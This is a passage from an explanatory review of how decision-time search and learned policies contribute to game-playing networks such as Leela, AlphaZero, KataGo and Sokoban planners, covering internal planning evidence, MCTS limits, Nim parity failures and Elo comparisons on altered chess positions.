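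Jenner answered that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often picked the right first move because it looked natural, without calculating why it was right. To avoid this, he had excluded puzzles that the small network could solve from his own set. p.b. had considered such a filter but expected readers to object that it selects positions where networks do badly. Their views were similar by the end. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of its weights store knowledge and patterns, but he disputed p.b.'s claim to have ruled out a substantial role for calculation. Both sets of results fit a network that looks ahead along short forcing lines and otherwise relies on patterns.

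### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence of planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns by trial and error and has no simulator of the game to search with. Unlike Leela, it has a loop, which runs the same three layers three times before each move. It also carries its memory from one move to the next, so researchers can give it more time to compute by making it stand still.

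Bush and colleagues trained probes to read from the network whether the player would later step onto each square and whether a box would leave it, and in which direction. Together, these readings form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes drops one that turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues held the player still for the first five moves of a level, the network had 15 extra runs through its layers, and the routes predicted the player's later moves better.

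They could also change the plan by altering the network's memory, using directions learned by the probes. In 200 levels with a short and a long way to reach the boxes, they tried to make the player take the long way. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for random alterations of similar size. Making the player push a box along a longer route was harder, but still worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts. Jenner and his co-authors lacked this kind of control in Leela.

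In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another network of this type to see how it builds its routes. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, and 59 of them hold planned paths. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high value on a square means a box there will go right. The network's weights extend each path from square to square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it, so another can replace it. If two paths compete for the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

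When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 58 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels lowered it by about 11 per cent. Wiping 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41 per cent, so the path channels' larger effect isn't just due to there being more of them.

They also report that showing the network the opening position ten times before it moves raises its success rate by 4.7 per cent. The gain is modest, but a network that only looked up stored answers would benefit little from the extra time. Bush and colleagues found that this benefit emerged during training along with the plans that their probes could detect. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a mesa-optimizer because it learned its planning procedure in training.

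Sokoban suits this kind of learning better than chess does because it has no opponent, each push affects only neighbouring squares, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board. The loop may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without one. They say it is still an open question whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

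### What the view predicts for unfamiliar positions

If strong policies look ahead, their mistakes should depend more on the length of the line they have to work out than on how unusual the position is. A policy should find a two-move mate on a strange-looking board and miss a ten-move mate on an ordinary one. Adding decision-time search should then help most with long lines, and for lines of similar length it should help about as much in unfamiliar positions as in familiar ones. If the policy only stores past results, it should make mistakes on strange boards even when the line is short.

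p.b. proposed a more direct test. Researchers would train a network to predict both the best move and whether there is a forced mate, but remove one tactical theme from the mate examples only. A network that looks ahead could still play through the right moves internally and recognize the mate at the end. Jenner expected a network to pass this test for a narrow theme and was much less sure about a broad one, such as all mates on the back rank. Neither of them ran the experiment.

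None of the chess studies tested the look-ahead mechanism systematically off-distribution. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles from ordinary human games, and p.b. measured Leela's answers to composed problems without examining how it reached them. Cruz leaves positions absent from the training data and chess with altered rules to future work. But he did build a few positions in which two different first moves each force mate on the next turn, a situation he could not find among the 4 million Lichess puzzles. In one of them Leela played neither move, although the head in layer 12 still weakly linked the right squares. This result is hard to interpret because Leela's training rewards winning but not speed.

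In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues show plans forming in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and even with no player on the board, but these are individual examples without success rates. Taufeeque and colleagues tried levels larger than the 10×10 boards used in training, after replacing the network's final layers, which fit only that size. The network failed a 16×16 level with a long zigzag route, but it solved that level and similar ones up to 25×25 when they multiplied the weights that carry information from one step to the next by 1.2. The planning procedure worked on the larger boards, but with the original weights it could not sustain such a long path.

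## The view that search repeats the network's mistakes

A third view is that search is limited by the quality of the network that supplies its priors and values. Extra visits improve play where the network is roughly right, but where the network is wrong about a kind of position, search mostly repeats the error.

Search can fail to correct a network error in two ways. The policy may give the right move so little probability that the search hardly tries it, or the value network may make the same error in every position the search evaluates.

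### Good moves that the search hardly tries

Suppose that the right move has a prior of 0.001, that c is 1.5, and that the program assumes an untried move to be 0.3 worse than the favourite on the scale from −1 to +1. After N visits to the position, the move's bonus is 1.5 × 0.001 × √N, while the favourite's own bonus has shrunk to almost nothing. The search first tries the move when

0.0015 · √N = 0.3, so √N = 200 and N = 40,000.

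At 800 visits, the bonus is only 0.04. If the move still looks 0.3 worse after the search has tried it, the search gives it about √N/200 of the first N visits, or ten of the first 4 million.

The 40,000 visits have to reach the position where the move is available, which may be several plies below the root (a ply is one player's turn). If the key move is the player's second, and a tenth of all visits reach the position before it, the root needs about 400,000 visits. It needs far more when the player has to find two unlikely moves in a row. Suppose both moves have a prior of 0.001, the opponent's reply between them is forced, and the first move looks 0.3 worse until the search finds the second. The first move then needs 40,000 visits. It gets only √N/200 visits when the root has N, so the root needs about 64 trillion.

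These figures assume a fixed c. In MuZero, a later DeepMind program, c grows with the number of visits, according to a formula given by He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*:

c = 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652).

With this formula, the search first tries the single move after about 22,000 visits, and the pair takes about 150 billion.

Deep winning moves are hard for search to find even without a policy to mislead it. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, tested UCT, an older form of MCTS that has no policy network, on artificial games with two choices per turn and a winning line planted in the tree. The number of visits that UCT needed grew exponentially with the depth of the key move, roughly as 2.37^(d/2) for a move d plies down. It grew this way because each time the search finds a win against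 one of the opponent's replies, it switches to another reply and has to find the win again there. A good policy reduces the number of visits by concentrating on a few likely replies, but in an unfamiliar position it may concentrate on the wrong ones.

The policy's influence does fade as visits accumulate. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the shares of visits y_a that AlphaZero's search gives to the moves approximate the shares that maximize

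Σ y_a Q_a − λ · Σ P_a ln(P_a / y_a).

The first sum is the average value of the moves, and the second is a penalty for departing from the policy. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) adds that all moves have equal selection scores at this optimum. With many visits, λ is about c/√N, so for c = 1.5 it falls from 0.053 at 800 visits to 0.0053 at 80,000. A longer search therefore relies less on the policy and more on the value estimates, which helps only if those estimates rank the moves better than the policy does.

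### Errors that averaging leaves in place

Suppose every evaluation in a branch is off by a shared error b, plus an individual error that is independent across positions and has standard deviation σ. The average of n evaluations is then off by b plus a random error of about σ/√n. With b = 0.4 and σ = 0.3, 10,000 visits reduce the random error to about 0.003 but leave the shared error at 0.4. For example, a Go network that scores a doomed group of stones as safe is likely to do so in every position that still contains the group. The average changes only when the search reaches the event that exposes the error, in this case the capture.

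Even then, the old evaluations stay in the average. Ramanujan and colleagues derive how many further visits it takes to outweigh them, and the same reasoning applies here. Suppose that a move has had 10,000 visits with an average of +0.5, that the next best move is worth +0.1, and that the search now finds a forced loss, so every new visit returns −1. The average falls to +0.1 after another

10,000 × (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 3,600 visits.

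In one of their artificial games, the losing first move looked better than the winning one in small samples. When the refutation of the losing move lay deep in the tree, UCT needed about 560 visits if its first few samples favoured the winning move, and about 3,800 if they favoured the losing one.

### Search traps, and search that makes play worse

Ramanujan and colleagues call a position a "search trap" if a player has just made a mistake that gives the opponent a short forced win. In a "soft trap", the opponent gains a large advantage instead of winning outright. They compared two-ply and eight-ply searches on 50 grandmaster games and found at least one soft trap in 52 per cent of the games. An averaging search can miss such traps because the one refuting line contributes little to the average. Even when they gave UCT the evaluation formula of an established chess program and 50,000 visits,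 it was only about as strong as a full two-ply search.

This result made MCTS look unsuitable for chess, but AlphaZero later surpassed Stockfish with an averaging search, so a good enough network makes up for much of the weakness. Simpler remedies can also work. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (2014) reports that either of two was enough to handle traps in Breakthrough, a board game won by getting a piece to the far side. One was adding a few sensible rules to the simulated games, and the other was MCTS-Solver, which records proven wins and losses separately from the averages.

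More search can even make decisions worse, an effect known as look-ahead pathology. Researchers found it in minimax search in the 1980s. Nguyen and Ramanujan found it in UCT in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. When the player to move is winning, at least one move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with probability γ. With γ = 1, where only one move keeps the win, UCT's choices got worse with more visits under every setting they tried. With γ = 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves and the search spread its visits widely, and with γ = 0.5 it hardly happened.

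They also proved that the effect can occur even when every evaluation is correct. If c is large enough, the search spreads its visits evenly over the tree. Deep in the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the two moves. The proof requires c to be at least √(N³ / (2 ln N)), which is about 330 for a search of 100 visits. That is far above anything a game program uses, but the effect also appeared in the experiments at much lower values. Judging by deep Stockfish searches, 40 to 50 per cent of chess positions have a γ above 0.9. But a chess game also passes through more forgiving positions, and in AlphaZero-style programs the priors keep the search from spreading its visits so evenly. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect appears in real games.

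Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, reports a similar decline in chess, with a different cause. When Leela played without its queen against a fixed opponent, it won 23 per cent of games at 100 visits per move, 35 per cent at 800, and 25 per cent at 20,000. Joshi attributes the decline to longer searches expecting better replies than a weaker opponent will find, so Leela stops setting the problems that a player without a queen depends on. A perfect value network wouldn't fix this, because the mistake is in what the search assumes about the opponent.

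### Nim, where correct play is known

In chess and Go, researchers usually have to judge a program's mistakes with another program. Nim avoids this problem because a simple rule gives the right move in every position. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. When the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who leaves an even number of ones in every column wins with correct play, because any reply leaves an odd number in at least one column.

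With heaps of 1, 3 and 5, the binary forms are 001, 011 and 101. The columns contain one, one and three 1s, which are all odd counts. Reducing the 5 to 2 leaves 001, 011 and 010, whose columns contain zero, two and two 1s. No other move makes all the counts even, so this is the only winning move.

The rule is easy to state but hard for a network to learn, because it depends on parity (whether a count is odd or even). If part of a chess board is hidden, the rest still gives some idea of who is ahead, but hiding a single heap in Nim can make it impossible to tell who is winning. Adding or removing one counter can also reverse the result.

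In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. The value network identified the winning side in about 90 per cent of positions with five heaps and in over 60 per cent with six. With seven heaps, it did about as well as guessing, and the policy's first choice was hardly better than a random move.

The five-heap program's policy failed just one move away from a position it handled well. In the starting position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, it gave 97.9 per cent to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of nine. If a player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, the heaps are 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the only winning move takes seven from the nine. The policy gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The search still hadn't found the winning move after more than 4 million visits, although the whole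 game has only 3,840 positions and working through each of them once would have solved it.

Zhou and Riis blame the policy's overconfidence, but their figures suggest that the value network was also at fault. Judging by its share of visits, the winning move received one of the first 64 visits, still only one of the first 65,536, and about nine of the first 4 million. The search tried the move early but rarely returned to it, presumably because the value network misjudged the position that followed.

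In a six-heap position, the search did correct the policy's mistake. The policy's top four choices all lost, but it gave none of them a probability above 47 per cent. The winning move had three of the first 1,024 visits, more than half of the first 65,536, and 99 per cent after 4 million.

At the start of the seven-heap game, the policy gave all the moves similar probabilities, so it wasn't hiding anything. The value network scored every resulting position close to zero, and after 4 million visits two of the three winning moves had about 1 per cent of the visits each. (The third move that Zhou and Riis list takes seven counters from the heap of nine, but by the rule above the winning number is three, so their figures don't cover that move.)

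Two control experiments suggest that the network is the source of the problem. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with a table that stores a separate entry for every position, the policy became about twice as accurate, although the values hardly improved. Within ten rounds of training, the network also learned a version of the game in which each player owns some of the heaps and the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. Zhou and Riis used one type of network and did not search exhaustively for better settings, so a different design might do better at ordinary Nim.

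In a later paper, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) proves that a class of networks with a fixed number of layers and weights of limited size and precision cannot compute parity on boards of every size. He also analyses a simplified form of search that plays a position out to the end with a single fixed policy. No matter how many times it does this, the search recovers only one part of the missing parity information, whereas using several suitably different policies recovers all of it. He also suggests getting around the limit by showing the network the previous position as well as the current one, or by letting it process the heaps one at a time.

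The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, which can compute parity in principle. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network whose weights were constructed instead of trained. It plays Nim with three heaps of up to seven counters and wins from all 448 positions where a win is possible. On small boards, then, the obstacle is learning the rule from self-play.

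Nim is an extreme case, but Zhou and Riis found a comparable failure in chess. In a position from a game against Stockfish, Leela missed a forced mate in five after more than a million search visits. They describe this as a blind spot of the policy, but the policy gave the correct first move a probability of 16.5 per cent, its second highest. The error must therefore have been later in the sequence of moves or in the network's value estimates.

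### When the program also learns the rules

AlphaZero's search applies the real rules of the game. MuZero's search instead uses a learned model, a network that predicts what follows from each move, and this adds a third source of error. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, explains that the model's internal state need not correspond to a board, because the model is trained only to predict policies, values and rewards. If the model is wrong about a move, the search may evaluate a position that could never arise. When a line of play ends the game, the search uses another prediction instead of the true result.

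He and colleagues trained MuZero on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared its model's predictions with what happened. The model became less accurate as the behaviour it had to evaluate moved further from the behaviour that had produced its training data. This limits how far search can improve on the policy, because the model is least reliable for the new behaviour that search would have to discover. The policy prior reduced the effect of these errors by keeping the search close to familiar actions, although the prior can also make AlphaZero's search miss a good move.

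Search still improved MuZero's results considerably in all three tasks, though He and colleagues note that some of the gain may come from the value network. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) gives a more optimistic account, finding that the model's predictions get worse over longer simulations but that the search corrects for many of these errors.

### Tricky positions that self-play avoids

Self-play can correct shared value errors only in positions that occur in its games. Joshi gives a chess example in which White can push a pawn to d6. The network scores the resulting position as almost exactly level, at 0.004, but a longer search scores it at −0.82, which is close to lost for White. Ordinary search detects the problem and correctly plays a rook move instead, but this keeps that position out of the training games, so training never corrects the network's score. The error can still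 mislead the program when a similar position comes up at the end of another line, where the search has no visits left to check it.

Joshi's search-contempt is a modified search that steers games towards positions that the network misjudges. It searches the opponent's replies normally for a small number of visits, five in the example, and then fixes each reply's share of visits for the rest of the search. The program thus plans against an opponent who searches only briefly, and it prefers moves that such an opponent would misjudge. In self-play, the opponent is the same network, so these moves lead into positions that the network itself gets wrong.

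Joshi estimates from a quick look through the games that unusual, complicated positions came up 20 to 30 times as often as in ordinary self-play. The evidence that ordinary self-play avoids these positions is one worked example and an informal count, from runs of 100 games per setting. Joshi did not train a network on the new games, so whether they would correct its errors is untested.

### When search corrects the network

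If search repeats the network's mistakes, it should add little in unfamiliar positions that the network misjudges, even if it adds a lot in ordinary ones. The view that policies only store past search predicts the opposite. If search repeats the network's mistakes, improvement should also be uneven as search increases. A program would keep making the same mistake over a wide range of visit counts, then change its choice fairly abruptly once the search tries the neglected move often enough or reaches the event that exposes the error, as it did in the six-heap game.

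Researchers can distinguish policy errors from value errors by manually raising the missed move's prior. If the search then chooses the move, the policy had given it too low a prior. If the search explores the move many times and still rejects it, either the value network's estimates are wrong or the search has missed a move later in the sequence.

An opponent who can steer the game into misjudged positions should be able to beat a program even when its search is very large. The cyclic attack in Go fits this prediction, since the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained still won 72 per cent of its games against KataGo at 10 million visits per move. Chess fortresses should be harder still for search, because it never finds a capture or checkmate that would show the extra material is useless.

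Search corrects the network most reliably when the policy gives the right move a reasonable prior and the decisive event is a few plies away. Zhou and Riis describe a chess position where Leela can force mate in two by giving up its queen. The policy gave a prior of 61 per cent to a knight move and 16 per cent to the queen sacrifice, but the value network already preferred the position after the sacrifice. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 visits and found the mate after 15.

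When search can't reach the end of the game, it depends on later positions being easier for the value network to evaluate. Captures and exchanges often make them easier by simplifying the board. This is less likely to help in an unfamiliar position, because the feature that made it unfamiliar, such as a locked pawn structure or a ring of stones, is usually still on the board several moves later.

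## How much strength search adds in ordinary positions

Search makes a program much stronger even in ordinary positions, so any gap between play with and without search in unfamiliar positions has to be compared with that gain. Compared with policy-only play, searching with 400 visits per move adds roughly 570 to 690 Elo points in chess, and 512 visits add about 1,760 in Go.

### Go

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with and without search in a tournament among Go programs. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move and 3,055 with its policy alone. By the Elo formula, the policy would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, a rate too low to check in a match. After two years of better training, the policy alone was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 with search running on 176 graphics processors.

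Wang and colleagues compare the policy of a 2022 KataGo network to a top-100 European player in one place and call it competitive with top professionals in another. Their appendix supports the first description. An almost identical network, playing without search under three accounts on the Go server KGS, ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th, among human players who stood between 6th and 78th in Europe. Server rankings are a rough guide to strength because people play casually there and some cheat.

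Wang and colleagues also made an estimate that doesn't rely on the server. They started from ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and assumed that with 80,000 visits it would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time. KataGo's original network was about as strong as ELF OpenGo's final one. The 2022 policy won 27 of 3,200 games against that original network at 1,600 visits, and they extrapolated from there to 80,000. They estimated the policy's rating at about 2,738 on the ranking site goratings.org, the level of a weak professional. The top human was rated 3,845 at the time, so the policy would score about one point in 590 games against him, which is too little to call it "competitive with top professionals".

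The first few visits add less strength per doubling than the visits that follow. With eight visits, the 2022 network was about 325 points stronger than its policy alone, or about 110 points per doubling. This fits Wu's observation that short searches seldom differ much from the policy. From 8 to 512 visits, the network gained another 1,437 points, or about 240 per doubling. The gains seem to shrink at higher visit counts, since the original network gained only about 150 points per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, although that figure is partly extrapolated.

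Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network is stronger than the best humans when it uses more than 128 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold at 64 visits for two newer KataGo networks, which they rate at 3,951 and 3,967 with that much search. The highest human rating on record was 3,877. Both estimates rely on the figure of 2,738, and the margin is small, but an error of 200 points would raise the threshold only to about 128 visits.

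The number of visits needed to pass the human record depends heavily on the network. Tseng and colleagues also trained their own transformer-based Go network, which needed 65,536 visits. In a faster configuration that they rate at 3,848, it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a difficult corner opening that had also caused problems for early versions of KataGo.

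### Chess

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran AlphaZero and Leela in one tournament, each in three versions. Every pair of entrants played 400 games from standard openings. Ruoss and colleagues also tested each version on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the program played the whole sequence of moves correctly.

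| | Policy only | One-move lookahead with the value network | Search with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, Elo | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| AlphaZero, puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| AlphaZero, time per move | 4.5 ms | 127 ms | 293 ms |
| Leela, Elo | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Leela, puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Leela, time per move | 4.3 ms | 117 ms | 116 ms |

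Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. These gains are much smaller than KataGo's at a similar number of visits. Draws compress the rating scale in chess, and Go games are longer, which gives the weaker side more chances to make mistakes. In puzzles, where a single mistake counts as failure, search removed nine tenths of AlphaZero's failures and nearly all of Leela's.

One-move lookahead gained 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also reports that one-move lookahead with a value network chooses better moves than policies do. In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on equal amounts of data, and one-move lookahead was 264 points stronger than a policy. This figure probably overstates the difference, because that policy had learned only Stockfish's best move in each position, whereas AlphaZero's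 learns a share of visits for every move. One-move lookahead is also slow. Ruoss and colleagues evaluated the moves one at a time, and for Leela this took as long as the 400-visit search, which was 440 points stronger.

The Leela network in this table is probably the one in which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. Ruoss and colleagues describe the table's network as convolutional, an older design, but *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identifies the network Jenner studied as a transformer with the same name and dimensions. If the two are the same, a network that looks a few moves ahead internally still gains more than 500 points from search in ordinary games, so its internal look-ahead does not provide most of the benefit of a short search.

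### The claim of grandmaster strength without search

Ruoss and colleagues built their own player to test how well a network could learn a search engine's evaluations. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. Given a position and a candidate move, the network outputs probabilities for 128 ranges of winning chance. The program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest average winning chance. The network is not given the position after the move, so the method falls between policy-only play and one-move lookahead.

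The network solved 95.4 per cent of the puzzles, but only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have simply memorized the answers. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, and the first version of the paper was titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. In a tournament against other programs, the network was rated 2,299, while its teacher, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move, was rated 2,711, which is 412 points higher.

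Chess programmers and forum readers objected to the title "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search". The post *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search* pointed out quirks in the player that required workarounds, one of which used search. When the network rated its top five moves all above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. Without this, the network sometimes drifted between different ways of winning and lost its advantage. According to a later update to the post, Ruoss and colleagues replied with unpublished results that supported the claimed strength.

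Other critics wanted games at tournament time limits, because a grandmaster plays better with several hours than with a few minutes, while a network without search gains nothing from the extra time. The network therefore looks stronger against grandmasters in fast games. These critics also wanted a comparison with Leela, whose developers had been improving policy-only play for years.

The later version of the paper largely grants both points. It restricts the grandmaster claim to human opponents on Lichess, and its tournament includes Leela. Leela's policy was about level with the new network, at 2,292 to 2,299, but used one pass per move where the new network uses about thirty. With one-move lookahead, Leela was 119 points ahead of the new network. Ruoss and colleagues also acknowledge that Chessformer, a newer Leela design that Monroe and Chalmers described in 2024, outperforms their transformers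 at a similar size with less computation. The original result is still substantial, because a general-purpose transformer with little chess-specific design learned from another engine's evaluations to play about as well as Leela's policy.

### The strongest policies since

As of August 2026, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, call Leela's released Chessformer the strongest chess network that plays without search, but they avoid the word "grandmaster" for it. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses the word for the same network and reports that its policy beat a player rated above 2100 in all five of their games. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because a player only 200 points stronger than the opponent would win five in a row about a quarter of the time, ignoring draws.

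Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further through self-play without search. They reasoned that a policy trained to imitate search learns which moves deserve attention, but has to choose one of them when no search follows. After about 2,000 training steps, the network solved 94.9 per cent of a set of 100,000 puzzles, up from 93.9, and 81 per cent of mates in four, up from 77. Its playing strength hardly changed. A version trained on puzzles alone gained the most in tactics but lost about 260 Elo points. Puzzle scores and game results therefore need separate baselines, since a policy can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

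Miłosz and colleagues also found that in 71 per cent of the puzzles the original policy failed, it had ranked the winning move second. This helps to explain why a few hundred visits improve play so much in ordinary chess, because a search soon tries the policy's second choice. The extra training, by contrast, solved none of the puzzles where the policy had given the solution a probability below about 5 per cent. Miłosz and colleagues connect the near misses to work by Sandmann and colleagues (2025) on a smaller Leela network, whose middle layers often favoured the winning move before the last layer switched to a safer one.

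### Trading training for search in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off between training and search. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On the largest board, he tested versions saved at different stages of training with between 1 and 512 visits per move. With each tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well using about a fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single visit.

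Suppose that a program trained for one day needs 450 visits per move to reach some level. At Jones's rate, and with a network of the same size, ten days of training would bring this down to 30 visits, and a hundred days to 2. In general, multiplying the training compute by k divides the search compute by

k^(log 15 / log 10) ≈ k^1.18.

Doubling the training cuts the search needed by a factor of about 2.3. A program would need about 200 times as much training to match a 512-visit search with a single visit. Jones also found that ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points while strength was still rising, so 15 times as much search should add about the same, or about 130 points for each doubling of search. Both gains eventually stop, because the best programs reached perfect play on these boards.

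Jones had expected search to need far less compute than training and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network over the whole distribution of positions. The rate at which one replaces the other is an average over the positions that came up in games between his programs, so it may not hold in positions that training rarely produces.

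The size of the gain also depends on how good the policy is, and a large gain can simply mean that the policy was weak. In 13×13 Hex, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a learned policy with search beat the same policy alone in 81.1 to 99.6 per cent of games, a lead of roughly 250 to 960 Elo points. Yet the version with search lost every game to a program that combined search with a handwritten-style heuristic instead of a neural network.

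### What distorts the comparisons

The pool of opponents can affect a program's rating as much as search does. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the 596-point difference between their network's ratings against people and against programs. People resign lost games, while programs play on and sometimes avoid losing. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more reliably. Finally, the two groups rarely meet on Lichess, so their ratings may have drifted apart. There is a similar difference between the 2600 rating given for Jenner's network and the 2224 that Ruoss and colleagues report for what is probably the same network, based on 37 Lichess games mostly against programs.

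Rating lists also differ in time limits and hardware. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, from a list of complete programs tested at longer time limits. The 1,152-point gap between Leela's 3,444 and its policy-only rating of 2,292 does not reliably measure how much search adds, because the two ratings are on different scales and probably come from different networks.

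Ruoss's transformer is at a disadvantage against the other programs in the tournament because its input is only the current position, without the move history. Chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, so the program checks whether its next move would complete a repetition and, if so, scores that move as a draw. It still can't detect that an opponent is about to force a repetition. Some of the points it loses this way are not due to its lack of search.

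In Go, the choice of reference opponent can move a rating by hundreds of points. Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits by comparing it with older programs of known human rank. Using Pachi at two different settings, they got ratings of 3,813, close to the best human in the world, and 3,419. Using GnuGo, they got 3,174, which is around 300th in the world. These distortions largely cancel when the same network plays the same opponents with and without search, as in Ruoss's tournament. A fair test on altered chess would keep that arrangement and change only the starting positions.

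## Policies alone on altered starting positions, material and rules

Two groups of researchers have tested chess policies on altered boards, but neither ran the same network with search. The networks nearly always made legal moves on boards unlike any in their training data, though they played full games noticeably worse. These results help show whether a policy weakens gradually or collapses when the game changes and no opponent is looking for its mistakes.

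Both groups trained transformers to imitate Stockfish on positions from Lichess games. The results apply only indirectly to AlphaZero and Leela, which learned from self-play games containing different positions.

### Shuffled starting positions

Chess960, or Fischer random chess, rearranges the pieces behind the pawns, with the same arrangement for both sides, so memorized openings are of little use. The two bishops must start on squares of opposite colours and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 starting positions. The pieces move as usual, except that castling is adapted to the new starting squares.

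Ruoss and colleagues entered their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, in Chess960 games on Lichess. Against bots, it reached a rating of 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary blitz. They conclude that the change was too large for their models to handle. Lichess rates Chess960 separately from ordinary blitz, so the two ratings come from different pools of games. If they were on a single scale, a player 515 points weaker than its opponent would score about 5 per cent. Ruoss and colleagues did not test their 270-million-parameter network in Chess960. It was 274 points stronger in their tournament and may also cope better with shuffled pieces.

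### Legal moves and good moves

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, controlled their network's training data more carefully. They trained Ruoss's 270-million-parameter design to predict Stockfish's preferred move in about 525 million positions. Before training, they removed the 0.43 per cent of positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes. In these, a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They did not restrict the network to legal moves.

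The network was tested on two familiar and six unfamiliar sets of about 1,000 positions each. The most extreme set gives White two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king.

| Test set | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top three | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% | 94.2% |
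| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% | 88.8% |
| Starting positions shuffled without restrictions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% | 13.8% |

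The network's knowledge of how the pieces move clearly carried over to new boards. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, it made only four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces, which have to stay put to shield their king from check. It handled pins correctly in the other 338 puzzles that contained one.

Whether a network picks legal moves without being restricted to them depends on its training. Ruoss and colleagues trained their main networks to score only legal moves, so training never corrected their scores for illegal ones. When these networks could pick from all 1,968 conceivable moves, they picked a legal one in 10.5 per cent of puzzles and almost never in other positions, although the positions were ordinary. Another network, which Ruoss and colleagues trained to name the best move, picked a legal move at least 99.5 per cent of the time.

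Agreement with Stockfish is a less reliable measure of move quality when several moves are good, so puzzles, which usually have only one good move, give the clearest comparison. Promoted pieces lowered the network's agreement with Stockfish by less than three percentage points, and the share of puzzles it solved from start to finish fell from 58.8 to 54.7 per cent. The change in material thus weakened the network's tactics only slightly, although the puzzles with promoted pieces had slightly shorter solutions than the ordinary ones, which may have made them a little easier.

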